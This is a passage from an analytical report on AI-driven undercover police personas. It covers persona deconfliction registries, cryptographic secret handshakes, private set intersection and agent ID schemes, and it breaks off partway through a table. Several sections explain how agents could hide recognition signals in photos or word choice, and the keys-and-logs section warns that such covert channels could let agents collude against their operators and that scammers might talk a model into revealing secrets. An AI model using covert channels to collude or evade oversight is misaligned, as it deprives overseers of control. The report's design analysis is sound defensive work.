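This resembles target deconfliction, but a registry that contained only suspects would miss the most important encounters. Suppose that one police force enters the account of a suspected pimp who is really another force's persona. The registry will show no match unless the second force has entered its persona too. Officers already enter their own plans in event deconfliction. A persona registry would need to include both the identities that an operator uses and the accounts that interest it.

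| One operator enters | Another operator enters | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A contact | A persona | Their agents have met or are about to meet |
| A contact | The same contact | Their operations may interfere with each other |
| A persona | A persona with the same phone number or wallet | One has taken over an identifier that the other gave up |

Storing personas in a registry is easier to justify than storing the accounts they contact. RISS lets officers enter an event in RISSafe without any suspicion of a crime, but it adds information about targets to RISSIntel only after a review under federal criminal intelligence rules, which require reasonable suspicion. Many of the people a persona contacts won't be suspected of anything. A registry could check every contacted account against its existing entries but store only the accounts of people the operator has grounds to suspect.

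Operators could also enter in the registry any invented payment details that their personas give out. Other operators could then check the registry before contacting a bank, so that they don't report a persona's details as a scammer's.

### Two operators and one match

Suppose one county runs the persona of the shy 14-year-old boy from the Overwatch catalogue and another runs the pimp persona. When the first county creates the boy, its software enters his account and phone number in the registry, along with a supervisor's name and number. A few weeks later, the agent playing the pimp finds the boy in a chat group and drafts a message to him.

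Before sending its message, the second county's software checks the boy's account against the registry. It identifies the account by the platform's permanent account number, since users can change or copy a display name. The registry finds the first county's entry, so the software holds the message. Each supervisor receives the other's name, agency and phone number.

The second county's supervisor now knows that someone has an interest in the account, but not whether the boy is a persona, a suspect or a child whom the police are protecting. The supervisors talk by phone, going through their agencies' switchboards if they have never spoken. The first explains that the boy isn't real, and the second tells the agent playing the pimp to leave him alone. Neither has to describe the rest of the case. If the check had come an hour later, the first county might already have saved the pimp's message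 as evidence of a crime.

Whenever a new identifier, such as a WhatsApp number or a wallet address, appears in a conversation, the software would need to submit it to the registry for another check. An agent that waits for others to write first would have to check them before replying.

The delay need not be long, because a computer can search even a large list in well under a second. A conversation has to wait for a person only when the search finds a match that needs review. The agent could make a harmless excuse while it waited, provided that it made no promises and asked for nothing.

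Detecting some overlaps may not require a shared registry. A company such as Massive Blue could compare its own customers' personas and keep them apart. Massive Blue has not said publicly whether it does this.

### An existing service for cryptocurrency wallets

A registry called Deconflict already matches wallet addresses. The available accounts of it are promotional, including an article on the police news site Police1 that ends with an invitation for officers to register. The article relies on Mudassar Malik, a US Secret Service agent whose experience helped shape the service. Malik worked on a cryptocurrency case before discovering that another agency had been investigating the same suspect for months.

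An officer searches for a wallet address to see whether anyone else is working on it, and reports it if nobody is. The officer doesn't have to enter a victim's name or an internal case number. More than 800 agencies in 26 countries joined in just over seven months, which suggests police will use a registry that asks for little information. There are no published figures for how many searches found a match, how many matches were useful, or how often officers followed up on them.

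Deconflict also uses AI to find other wallets that have traded with the one an officer enters. This works like the search radius in event deconfliction, but distance is measured in transactions instead of miles. It can connect two cases that have no wallet in common, but too wide a search would connect almost everyone, since many unrelated people use the same large exchanges. A persona registry that linked accounts sharing a photograph or a phone number would also have to choose how widely to search.

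Police1 says the service's anonymised case identifiers would keep even a breach from exposing actionable details, which seems too optimistic. A criminal who obtained only the list of wallets would learn which ones the police were watching and could empty them.

### Missing and outdated entries

A registry can find a match only if both operators use it. If half of all personas belong to members and encounters are random, only a quarter of encounters between operators will involve two members. With 90% membership, the figure is 81%. *Support for Event Deconfliction Systems in Support of Officer Safety and Wellness*, a resolution by the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), states that deconfliction works best when every agency in a region routinely takes part.

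Not all agencies take part yet. Washington/Baltimore HIDTA reported that 169 agencies in its region participated in case coordination in 2025, but only 72 in officer-safety efforts. Some of the others may rarely carry out risky operations. A persona registry could avoid relying on officers to remember to check, because the operator's software could block the first message until the check is complete. A state could require this when it buys the software or funds it with a grant, as Arizona funded Pinal County's.

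Entries that expire too soon can fail to prevent conflicts, as the double raid on the border shows. A raid ends within hours, but a persona's conversation can go on for weeks, and its messages may turn up in someone else's investigation years later. Experts who worked on the model act could not agree on how long to keep entries. Keeping them forever would also cause errors, since phone companies reassign old numbers to ordinary customers and the officer named as a contact may have changed jobs.

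The operator's software could renew each entry weekly while the persona is active. When the renewals stopped, the registry could mark the entry as old without deleting it. If another operator later matched that entry, the registry would prompt them to look into the history before treating the account as a current persona.

### Too many alerts

Case Explorer had 4,797 users and 313,389 investigative matches. If all the matches came from one year, that is about 65 per user, and most matches presumably alert at least two people. Officers who receive several alerts a week, few of them important, may stop calling. The case of the HSI agent whose DICE entry led to no call shows the harm that can follow, although why the FBI did not call is unknown.

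Persona agents would make this worse because they contact so many people. In the earlier example, two operators each run 50 personas on a platform of 10,000 accounts, and every persona contacts 50 accounts at random. On average, there would be about 25 contacts between one operator's personas and the other's, and both operators would contact about 490 of the same ordinary people. A registry that stored every contact and reported every match would send roughly 20 alerts about shared contacts for each contact between personas. If it stored only suspects, and one contact in 20 became a suspect, the alerts about shared contacts would fall to about 50 or fewer.

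Identical alerts protect cover better than ranked ones. If the registry marked meetings between personas as urgent and left the rest for a weekly list, an urgent alert would reveal that the account was another operator's persona before the supervisors had spoken. Identical alerts interrupt more conversations, but storing fewer contacts seems a better way to reduce interruptions than ranking the alerts.

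### Leaks and fishing

A complete list of police personas would be extremely valuable to criminals. The German government refused to disclose how many fake accounts it has, even in classified form, so its intelligence offices would be unlikely to give the names of those accounts to a shared registry.

A registry can convert each phone number into a code, called a hash, and compare the codes instead of the numbers, but on its own this gives little protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a thief whose computer could test a billion a second would recover every number on the list within ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this unless someone steals the key too.

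A member could also misuse the registry without stealing anything. The model act considers an officer who enters a friend's address to find out whether the police are watching it. The act would prohibit such entries and let each state set the penalties. Such searches could be much more productive in a registry of personas, because a corrupt officer could submit all 200 members of a chat group in a few seconds to look for the undercover ones.

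A pointer system discourages this because a match alerts both sides, giving the operator whose persona was found the name and phone number of the officer who searched. This deterrent fails if the officer uses a stolen login. It also doesn't apply when there is no match, and a drug dealer may only want to confirm that there is none.

The registry's managers would therefore need to look at the pattern of checks. An operator that checked 200 accounts and wrote to none of them would stand out, if the managers could see how many messages it had sent. They could also plant decoy accounts that no honest operator had a reason to look up. Case Explorer's administrators already monitor for improper use, but a persona registry would also need to limit the number of checks, since a program can submit far more than a person can.

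### Who would run it

Judging by the existing systems, members need not trust each other much. Agencies own the data they enter, and a match releases only contact details. By law, the board of each HIDTA region must give federal agencies and state or local agencies equal voting strength. The interfaces let each region keep its own system. A persona registry could copy all these features and also hire an outside auditor to examine who had searched for what.

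But these arrangements don't create goodwill. On the border, only half of the agents surveyed were comfortable checking targets with the other agency. The inspectors general recommended a written agreement between the FBI and HSI, and the FBI accepted. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, HSI's parent agency, objected that an agreement was unsuitable because so many investigations overlapped and extended to other agencies, according to The Washington Times (2019). Agents on joint task forces reported better cooperation, so a persona registry might work better if it started with a few agencies that already work together than if it launched nationally.

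Members would also need a rule for who gives way after a match. Of the 471 survey respondents who had disagreed with the other agency about deconfliction or sharing information, 227 could not resolve the dispute. Giving priority to the first entry would be simple, but it would reward operators for entering accounts early to claim them. One FBI agent complained that HSI had claimed a target after reading the FBI task force's report. A decision by a prosecutor or another official whom both sides had chosen in advance would be harder to manipulate.

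Researchers and scambaiters would need a separate registry, because the three police systems don't admit them. A banking association or a university could host it, and an interface to the police systems could return only a contact. The host would have to vet members carefully, since a scammer could pose as a scambaiter to find out which victims were fake.

Outsiders can have legitimate reasons to see the entries too. The model act would exempt entries from public records requests and subpoenas, including criminal ones. The same exemption for a persona registry could prevent a defendant from learning that a supposed accomplice was another agency's software. A judge could instead examine the relevant entries in private.

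Some operators will not trust any host with a list of their personas, however good its rules are. They would need a way to compare lists without handing them over, such as private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the shared entries and the sizes of the lists.

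## Recognising an ally without revealing cover

Allied operators can compare lists of their agents before the agents meet, or give them a signal to exchange when they do. An adversary who can recognise the signal can find undercover agents, and one who can produce it can pose as an ally. Outsiders now know the codeword "alaye", which Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other, so they can use it to identify scammers or to pose as them. Armed forces faced this problem in the Second World War, and cryptographers have since found partial solutions.

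### Identification friend or foe

Military aircraft carry a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station sends a radio challenge, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Germany's wartime transponder replied with a code chosen for the day, which let ground controllers identify the aircraft, but it could not verify who had sent the challenge. The British built a transmitter that triggered the German transponders, and British fighters followed the replies to the aircraft.

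Later systems put a code in the challenge too, and the transponder stays silent if that code is wrong. A modern challenge and response works in three steps:

1. The challenger sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The other party combines the number with a secret key and returns the result.
3. The challenger does the same calculation and compares the two results.

An eavesdropper who records the reply can't use it again, because the next challenge will contain a different number.

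A correct reply shows that the other party has the key, but a party that stays silent may still be friendly or neutral. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, and a small civilian plane may not carry one. The American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, in what the U.S. Navy calls a friendly fire incident. The strike group's friend-or-foe identification equipment had been failing for weeks and almost nobody had dealt with it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

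The equipment was only part of the problem. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) also lists a shift change in the ship's combat centre and a radar fault on a surveillance plane among the reasons returning jets appeared as "unknown" on the ship's screens. Task & Purpose reported that the ship and the carrier's aircraft had also trained together less than planned.

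A persona agent would learn even less from silence, because most of the accounts it meets belong to ordinary people. Suppose that 10% of a police persona's contacts are other police personas, 10% are offenders and 80% are neither, and that 90% of the police personas and none of the other contacts answer a challenge correctly. About 11% of the contacts that don't answer correctly would then be offenders, up from 10% before the challenge. An agent should therefore treat a correct answer as a reason to stop, but infer almost nothing from silence.

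### Signals and mimics

Evolutionary game theory shows what happens to a signal that anyone can copy. In the game below, two agents meet and each cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defectors always defect. Signallers display a signal, cooperate with anyone else who displays it and defect against everyone else. Mimics display the signal but always defect.

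| Points earned by | Against a defector | Against a signaller | Against a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signaller | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mimic | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A few signallers can invade a population of defectors. If they make up a share s of the population, a signaller averages 1 + 2s points and a defector averages 1, so signallers do better however rare they are. Once mimics appear and make up a share m, the averages are

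signaller: 1 + 2s − m

mimic: 1 + 4s

Mimics always do better than signallers, and once mimics outnumber signallers by more than two to one, signallers do worse than even plain defectors. When the signallers are gone, everyone defects again.

The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion, which he called a secret handshake, in his 1990 article *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. His main result concerns games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that a few newcomers can't displace. If one of these strategies has a lower payoff than another, mutants with a signal that doesn't reduce their payoff can replace it by using the better strategy among themselves. The game in the table has only one stable strategy, defection, so the improvement there is temporary.

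Changing the 5 in the table to a 2 makes cooperation stable as well. A rare mimic would then earn less from signallers than they earn from each other, so copying the signal would put it at a disadvantage. Two police forces are probably in this position, since neither gains by continuing to deceive the other's persona. A scammer who copied their signal could gain a lot, for example by persuading police personas to leave the scammer alone. The forces can trust each other to use a signal honestly, but they need one that scammers can't copy.

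Persona agents also have to decide how openly to signal. *Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling* (2015), by Smaldino and colleagues, compares overt signals, which everyone can read, with covert ones, which mainly people similar to the sender understand. In their model, covert signals succeed because they don't alienate dissimilar people who might still be useful partners. Overt signals do best when there are few chances to communicate and covert signals often go wrong. Persona agents have many chances to communicate, which favours covert signals. But the model treats a dissimilar person only as a less suitable partner. A scammer has a reason to study any signal that might reveal the police, so a hint that most people would miss is not enough protection.

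### Cryptographic secret handshakes

In a challenge and response, one party still has to prove first that it belongs to a group. If that party is a police persona, it may be revealing its membership to a scammer. In cryptography, a secret handshake is an exchange that reveals membership of a group only to another member. *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2003) gave the first formal definition and a working scheme.

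An administrator runs the group and keeps a secret number, s. The administrator gives each member a list of random pseudonyms, unrelated to any cover identity, and a secret for each pseudonym. To make each secret, the administrator hashes the pseudonym to a point on an elliptic curve, H(pseudonym), and multiplies that point by s.

The scheme depends on a function called a pairing, written ê, which turns two points into a number and lets a multiplier move from one point to the other. If A and B are the pseudonyms of two members, then

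ê(s·H(A), H(B)) = ê(H(A), H(B))ˢ = ê(H(A), s·H(B))

The first member can calculate the left-hand side from its own secret and the other's pseudonym, and the second can calculate the right-hand side in the same way. Both get the same key without knowing s.

A toy version uses ordinary numbers instead of points. Here s is 5, and the two pseudonyms hash to 3 and 4. The administrator multiplies each hash by 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 11, so the members' secrets are 4 and 9. Each member multiplies its secret by the other's hash, raises 2 to that power and keeps the remainder after division by 23. One computes 2¹⁶ and the other 2²⁷, and both get the key 9. If the second party belonged to a different group whose s was 2, it would get 4, and the keys would not match. Anyone with a secret could find s by division in the toy version, but the real scheme assumes that this is infeasible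 with points on the curve.

The exchange takes three messages:

1. The first party sends a pseudonym and a random number.
2. The second party sends its own pseudonym and random number, plus a hash of the key combined with everything sent so far.
3. The first party checks that hash and, if it is correct, returns a different hash of the same information.

A non-member can't produce the right hash or distinguish the hash it receives from random characters. Balfanz and colleagues give the example of Alice, a member of a banned democracy movement, who tries the handshake with a stranger called Dolores. The handshake fails, so Alice knows that Dolores isn't a member. Dolores learns only that they don't share a group, and she can't rule out that Alice was using credentials from her driving licence.

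A group could achieve something similar with one shared password, but a single leak would expose everyone, and nobody could tell who had leaked it. In Balfanz and colleagues' scheme, the administrator can look up the pseudonyms in a recorded handshake to find out whose credentials someone used. Members who pool their secrets can't impersonate anyone outside their pool.

The administrator can remove a member in two ways. One is to send everyone a list of the member's pseudonyms and tell them to abandon any handshake that uses one. This works only if everyone's list is up to date, and the list can grow long because members need a fresh pseudonym for each handshake to stop an observer from linking their conversations. The other is to build the date into each secret so that it soon expires, and to issue new secrets only to members in good standing. Expiring secrets seem better for persona agents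 because an operator's software can collect new ones automatically every day.

Members can also have roles, such as investigator or fraud analyst, and can require a particular role to complete a handshake. *Secret Handshakes with Dynamic and Fuzzy Matching*, by Ateniese and colleagues, describes a scheme in which each party can specify the other's group as well as their role. A police persona could therefore recognise a bank's scambaiter without the police and the bank joining the same group. The calculations are not a serious obstacle, since in 2003 a handshake took 2.2 seconds on a desktop computer at a security level that was then standard, which is less time than a person takes to type a reply.

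The scheme still requires trust in the administrator, who knows s and could use it to test any account willing to start a handshake. But the administrator doesn't need to know which social media accounts belong to which members, so a thief who copied the administrator's records would not immediately have a list of personas, as they would with an ordinary registry.

### Handshakes inside a conversation

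A persona posing as a 14-year-old boy can't send a suspected trafficker a line of random characters without ruining its cover. The cryptography hides whether a handshake succeeded, but an observer can still see that one took place. Balfanz and colleagues point out that if only one group uses the scheme, anyone who completes a handshake must belong to it. They recommend that many groups use the same scheme for routine purposes, so that using it reveals little. Undercover police are unlikely to have that protection soon.

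An agent could hide the characters in a photograph or in its choice of words. The two agents would have to agree on where to look, and messaging apps often compress photographs, which can destroy hidden data. A scammer who knew the hiding place could look there too. To avoid exposing the agent, every photograph its persona sent would need to contain something that looked like a handshake, whether or not the agent wanted one, and so would many photographs from ordinary people.

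The agents' behaviour after a handshake can also give them away. Balfanz and colleagues note that two parties who keep talking after a handshake have probably recognised each other. Persona agents would more likely stop talking. If one account in a chat group stops talking to certain members within a minute of exchanging photographs with them, the group's owner may notice the pattern. The agents could instead continue with small talk and let the conversation fade over a day or two.

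A scammer could even pass a test without any credentials. Suppose a scammer is talking to two police personas from different forces. When the first persona starts a handshake, the scammer forwards its message to the second, then sends the second's reply back to the first. Both personas complete the handshake and conclude that the scammer's accounts belong to police. The scammer never learns the key but might still get both forces to leave.

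Including the account names in the hashes would prevent this. The first persona would include its own account and the scammer's, because it appears to be talking to the scammer. The second persona would include a different pair of accounts, so the hashes would not match. The handshake that Balfanz and colleagues describe contains pseudonyms but no account names, so police would have to add them.

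### Comparing lists without showing them

Operators can avoid any signalling in the conversation by comparing lists elsewhere, using private set intersection. One version builds on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key. *SAGA* (2025), a proposed security system for AI agents, describes the basic method. One party raises a public number g to a secret power x, the other raises it to a secret power y, and they exchange the results. Each then raises what it receives to its own secret power, and both get gˣʸ because the order of the powers makes no difference. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

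To compare lists, two police forces replace g with their entries:

1. Each force hashes every account on its list to a number.
2. Each raises its numbers to its own secret power and sends them to the other.
3. Each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. Both look for results that appear on both lists.

Here is the calculation with 23 as the prime number. The first force's secret power is 3 and the second's is 5. Both have an account that hashes to 4, and the first also has one that hashes to 9:

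| Account | Hash | After its owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first force's list, shared | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| On the second force's list, shared | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| On the first force's list only | 9 | 16 | 6 |

The shared account becomes 3 on both sides, so each force knows the other has it. The second force sees 16 and 6 for the remaining account but has nothing that matches. A real system would use a prime number hundreds of digits long or an elliptic curve, because with a prime as small as 23 anyone could try every possible power.

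Forces that want to reveal less at first can shuffle the numbers before returning them in step 3. They then learn how many accounts they share but not which ones. If the answer is zero, as it often will be, they can stop there.

If the forces only hashed the phone numbers, they could be recovered by trying every possible number, as with a stolen registry. The secret powers prevent this, because the second force could not test a guess against the 18 in the table without knowing that the first had used 3 as its secret power.

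But either force can test guesses by putting them on its own list, much as a corrupt officer could with a registry. Balfanz and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier private matchmaking protocol that let anyone search for air marshals by generating the key for that term.

A limit on list size prevents exhaustive searches. At 1,000 entries a day, trying every ten-digit number would take more than 27,000 years. The limit does little against an officer with a shortlist, who could enter all of it on the first day. An independent body could provide stronger protection by certifying, before an entry counts, that the operator controls the persona or has been in contact with the account. However, that body might then see the entries, a disclosure that private set intersection was supposed to make unnecessary.

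Comparing lists takes little computing at the scale on which intelligence offices work. If each of Berlin's 413 fake accounts and Brandenburg's 287 had 50 contacts, the offices' full lists of accounts and contacts would contain 21,063 and 14,637 entries. Each office would do 35,700 calculations, which would take under four seconds at 10,000 a second. Comparing every pair of Germany's 17 offices would take 136 such runs.

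Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so the offices would have to use permanent account numbers. A display name with an extra full stop would produce a completely different hash. Looser matching is possible but introduces errors. Wen's *An Efficient Privacy-Preserving Sattelites Collision Detection Method* tested approximate matching as a quick way to find satellites that might collide. The approximate version needed far less computation than calculating each risk exactly, but at one setting it missed about 20% of the dangerous pairs. The source is a summary of a personal project, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure, but any looser matching will face a similar trade-off.

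### How satellite operators compare secret plans

Satellite operators have a similar problem, because they want to avoid collisions without telling each other exactly where their satellites are going. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a program that lets two operators calculate the chance of a collision while keeping their orbital data private. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

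The program uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing them. One common approach splits each input into random shares. To share the number 7, for example, an operator can give 18 to one computer and 12 to another. The shares add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, but neither share reveals anything alone. A second operator shares the number 5 as 9 and 19. The first computer adds its shares to get 27, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the second adds its shares to get 31, which leaves a remainder of 8. The two remainders add up to 12, the sum of 7 and 5, and neither computer has seen either input.

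Multiplication is slower because the computers have to exchange messages, and calculating the probability of a collision, which is a double integral, takes many multiplications. Hemenway and colleagues proved their program secure against an operator who follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages. They also showed how to add checks that enforce honest behaviour.

Newer results are faster, though they aren't all for the same task. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues (*The Final Security Frontier*, 2026) used secure computation to steer satellites away from each other when they are less than 500 kilometres apart. The computation took 7.38 seconds on radiation-tolerant hardware. Another task with three satellites took 0.28 seconds when everyone followed the rules, and 2.7 seconds with protection against participants who broke them.

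A different method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server calculate with encrypted data that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Collision-Risk Assessment for LEO Satellites* (Lage, Hörmann and colleagues) found that no existing scheme of this kind met all the requirements for satellites, which include finishing the calculation 24 hours before a possible collision.

Researchers disagree about what the satellite operators need to hide. In *Cryptographic Security for Satellite Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Fedele, Petersen and colleagues argue that Hemenway and colleagues hid positions and velocities unnecessarily, since public databases already contain them. They think the sensitive part is the data on measurement errors, which can reveal what sensors a satellite has. Lage and colleagues do consider trajectories sensitive, and point out that observers on the ground don't know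 about planned manoeuvres. Both arguments seem right, since the public can know where a satellite is now without knowing where it will be next week.

The same distinction applies to persona agents. An operator needs to hide that a persona's account belongs to the police. It may also need to hide plans that nobody can observe yet, such as a meeting with a suspect on Friday. Hiding the account name achieves little, because everyone the persona talks to can see it.

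Two police forces could use secure computation to check whether any of their planned raids would come within 500 metres and an hour of each other. Each force would enter the places and times of its raids and receive only a yes or no. A call between the two Detroit precincts would have been simpler, but forces that don't want to disclose an address might accept this method. They would still have to limit the number of checks, since a dishonest force could enter invented raids at different addresses and use the answers to find a real one.

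Satellite operators have less reason to cheat in this way, because they could lose their own satellite if they gave a false orbit. Even so, secure collision analysis was still in development in 2026, more than a decade after it was first proposed. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) describes ShareSat, which the European Space Agency funds, as an improvement on a prototype from 2015. In *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, Varkel (2026) was still working on how to estimate positions between measurements accurately enough. This slow progress suggests that police should not expect to move quickly from a working demonstration to routine use.

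### Protocols for AI agents

Researchers and companies have published several ways for AI agents to authenticate each other, but most are for agents that are open about what they are. One of these is A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that A2A agents advertise their abilities on a standard "agent card". A persona agent that published such a card would lose its cover.

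Other proposals restrict which agents can talk to each other. In *SAGA*, users register their agents, which then use Diffie-Hellman to agree on keys. *MAGIQ* (2026) adds a contact policy that lists the agents each agent may talk to and how many sessions they may have. A central provider checks the policies of both agents before it puts them in touch. This would not help two allied personas much, because neither would know to ask for the other, and the provider would learn who wanted to contact whom.

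*InterSAGE* (2026) comes closer to a handshake. Two agents challenge each other to show their credentials, then receive temporary permissions limited to what both are allowed to do. That limit would be useful for allies, because two police agents that recognised each other could exchange only a supervisor's phone number. But *InterSAGE* is meant to establish who an agent is, while a secret handshake has to hide that from anyone outside the group.

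Nobody appears to have published a case of AI agents using secret handshakes or private set intersection to find allies. The components exist, so the gap is probably due more to a lack of demand than to a technical barrier. Any police force that had built such a system would also have good reason not to publish it.

*MAGIQ* uses cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, and an operator that runs long investigations should consider doing the same. A partner that kept the messages from a private set intersection could later use a quantum computer to find the other side's secret power, then test every possible phone number against the old list. An attacker with a quantum computer and one member's credentials could calculate the administrator's secret in the handshake of Balfanz and colleagues, then recognise other members in any handshakes it had recorded.

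### Stolen keys, infiltrators and outsiders

Cryptography can show that an account has a valid key, but not that the right person is using it. Because of this risk, air forces in the Second World War fitted identification friend or foe (IFF) sets with explosives so that crews could destroy them before capture. Expiring credentials also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. If a credential lasts a day, the thief can use it to look for other members for at most a day.

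An infiltrator is harder to stop because the group keeps issuing them new credentials. The risk of infiltration grows with membership. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance of having at least one compromised member by the end of that year, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Small groups are safer but miss more encounters between allies, so operators might do better with several regional groups than with one national group.

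The handshake also gives an infiltrator an advantage. The second party sends its proof first, in message 2, so an infiltrator who starts a handshake can identify the other party as a member and then stop replying, which looks to the other party like an ordinary failure. Balfanz and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't guarantee fairness, but say this isn't serious because only a member can exploit it. This is less reassuring for undercover officers, because a corrupt colleague may be more dangerous to them than a stranger.

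A partial remedy is possible because the infiltrator has to use a real pseudonym to get a valid proof. If operators save failed handshakes as well as successful ones, and report the failures, the administrator can check whether any involved a pseudonym that the group had issued. A handshake between two genuine members should almost never fail, so even a few such failures from one member would justify an investigation.

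Handshakes and list comparisons can't stop a mutual deception spiral between a police persona and a scammer's persona, because adversaries have no reason to take part in them. They also don't help strangers who have never heard of each other's groups. In both cases, an operator must rely on limits to its own agent's conduct or on credentials that apply to agents generally.

### Keys and logs

A covert channel that helps agents recognise allies could also help them collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Operators should therefore keep the keys and logs in ordinary software that the language model can't control.

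A language model can't reveal a key it has never had, even to a scammer who may be able to talk it into revealing something from its instructions. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a system for agents that share encrypted data, relies on a separate program with fixed rules to protect the data, and its security analysis assumes that an adversary may control everything the language model writes. A persona agent's operator could likewise have a separate program run the handshake and notify a supervisor.

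The program would not need to tell the model the result. After a match, it could instruct the model, without giving a reason, to make an excuse and end the conversation. This would prevent the model from mentioning the other operation by accident. It would also avoid relying on how models behave when they know they are talking to another AI, which experiments have found to be inconsistent.

Operators also need logs because a secret handshake leaves no proof. Balfanz and colleagues designed it so that a member can't prove to outsiders that the other party was a member, since either one could have forged the whole record. This protects an undercover officer whose ally is later compromised, but if a defendant claims in court that an accomplice was really a police persona, the handshake can't show whether this is true. Each operator should keep a signed and dated record of its personas' messages,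 handshakes and matches, so that a court can check the claim.

The logs would be as valuable to a criminal as a registry would be. If each operator keeps its own, a single theft exposes one operation rather than all of them. Operators should also store each log apart from the computers that run the persona, because those computers are in daily contact with the people most likely to want it.

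## Agent IDs, disclosure laws and the case for fewer personas

Registries and handshakes help only the operators that use them. To cover the rest, a government or a platform could require an agent ID, a verifiable identifier that links an AI agent to information about it, such as its operator. An ID that anyone can read would expose a persona agent, so the agent could stay covert only if access to its ID were restricted. Some critics doubt that operators of covert personas should get this help at all and would rather have fewer such personas.

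### What an agent ID would contain

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that each ID identify an agent instance, one copy of an agent with its own user, history, tools and memory. Two copies of the same model can have different operators and behave differently, so an ID for the model alone would provide little information about either copy.

An ID could also link to the person or company responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to a licence plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. The ID could carry certificates too, such as a statement of which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it.

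An ID could help an investigator connect harm on several websites to one agent, or trace a group of agents back to the agent that created them. A platform could also use it to block one agent without blocking others that use the same model. Internet addresses and login tokens are poor substitutes, since many users can share an address and a token usually works for only one service.

A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites it had not certified. Untrustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from a seal, and scammers would have a similar reason to seek certificates for their agents.

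### From issuing an ID to revoking it

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete procedure that uses decentralised identifiers, which an operator creates and records on a blockchain without asking a central registrar. Each identifier comes with pairs of keys. In each pair, the private key produces signatures that anyone can check with the public key.

1. The operator registers the identifier with two pairs of keys. It keeps one private key for managing the identity and gives the agent the other for daily use.
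2. An issuer asks the operator for a signed statement that the agent belongs to it. The issuer also tests the agent, for example by looking for a watermark that shows which model wrote its reply, and then signs a credential.
3. When another agent wants to check the credential, it sends a random number. The first agent returns the number and the credential, signed with its own key.
4. The other agent checks both signatures. It also confirms that it trusts the issuer, that the credential belongs to this agent and that it has not expired.

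A toy version of a common signature scheme shows why nobody can alter the credential undetected. Suppose the credential hashes to 5 and the issuer's private key is 7. The issuer raises 5 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 14. The public key is 3, so anyone can raise 14 to the power of 3, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone changes the credential so that it hashes to 6, the signature no longer matches. Real keys are so large that nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

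Registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds on a test network and would have cost about $0.88 on the real one. Checking an identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. Adding tests of whether the agent was working and remembered the conversation brought the exchange to about 13.5 seconds, both for one pair of agents and for 50 pairs at once. That delay would hardly matter in a text chat, where a persona agent already avoids replying instantly.

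An issuer may need to revoke a credential before it expires because a thief has copied the agent's key or a county has ended its contract. AgentDID's check covers the expiry date but not whether the issuer has revoked the credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for website logins, calls revocation a largely unsolved problem. If an agent has passed some of its authority to other agents, and those agents can prove that authority without contacting the issuer, they may never learn that the credential was revoked.

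South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, because a fast program can do a lot of harm before the credential expires. A thief who stole a credential valid for ten conversations could use it for at most ten, provided that the services accepting it shared a count of its uses.

### What the designs prove

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem: whoever runs an agent can secretly change what it writes. The paper's Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools and a way to check the output of each. The ID is a hash of this document, so any change to the list changes the ID.

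One way to check the output is to use a notary. The operator's computer and the notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the company that runs the model. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the operator's computer can read the messages. The notary signs a record of the exchange, and the operator can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as passwords.

The proof slows the agent down. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds to answer without a notary. With one, it took about 2.5 seconds for the first message and 6.6 seconds for the 32nd. The time grew because each request contained the whole conversation so far.

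This could help a court decide whether a police persona's messages came from the declared model or had been rewritten by an officer. But the operator chooses which messages to provide proofs for, and could leave out a conversation in which the persona pressed a suspect too hard. It could also present an old proof as new. The document does not have to name the operator either.

The OpenID Foundation's white paper is about who authorised an agent. An agent often uses its owner's login, so a website's records don't show which of them acted. Under delegated authority, the agent has a token that names both the user and the agent. It can also give another agent a narrower version of its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to book travel could let a second agent search for flights but not pay for them. According to South, existing standards handle this well within one organisation but not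 across several. They also don't cover agents that operate a web browser as a person would, which is how many persona agents could use social media.

| Design | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | A trusted issuer vouched for this agent's attributes | Early revocation and privacy | $0.88 to register, about 6.5 seconds to check |
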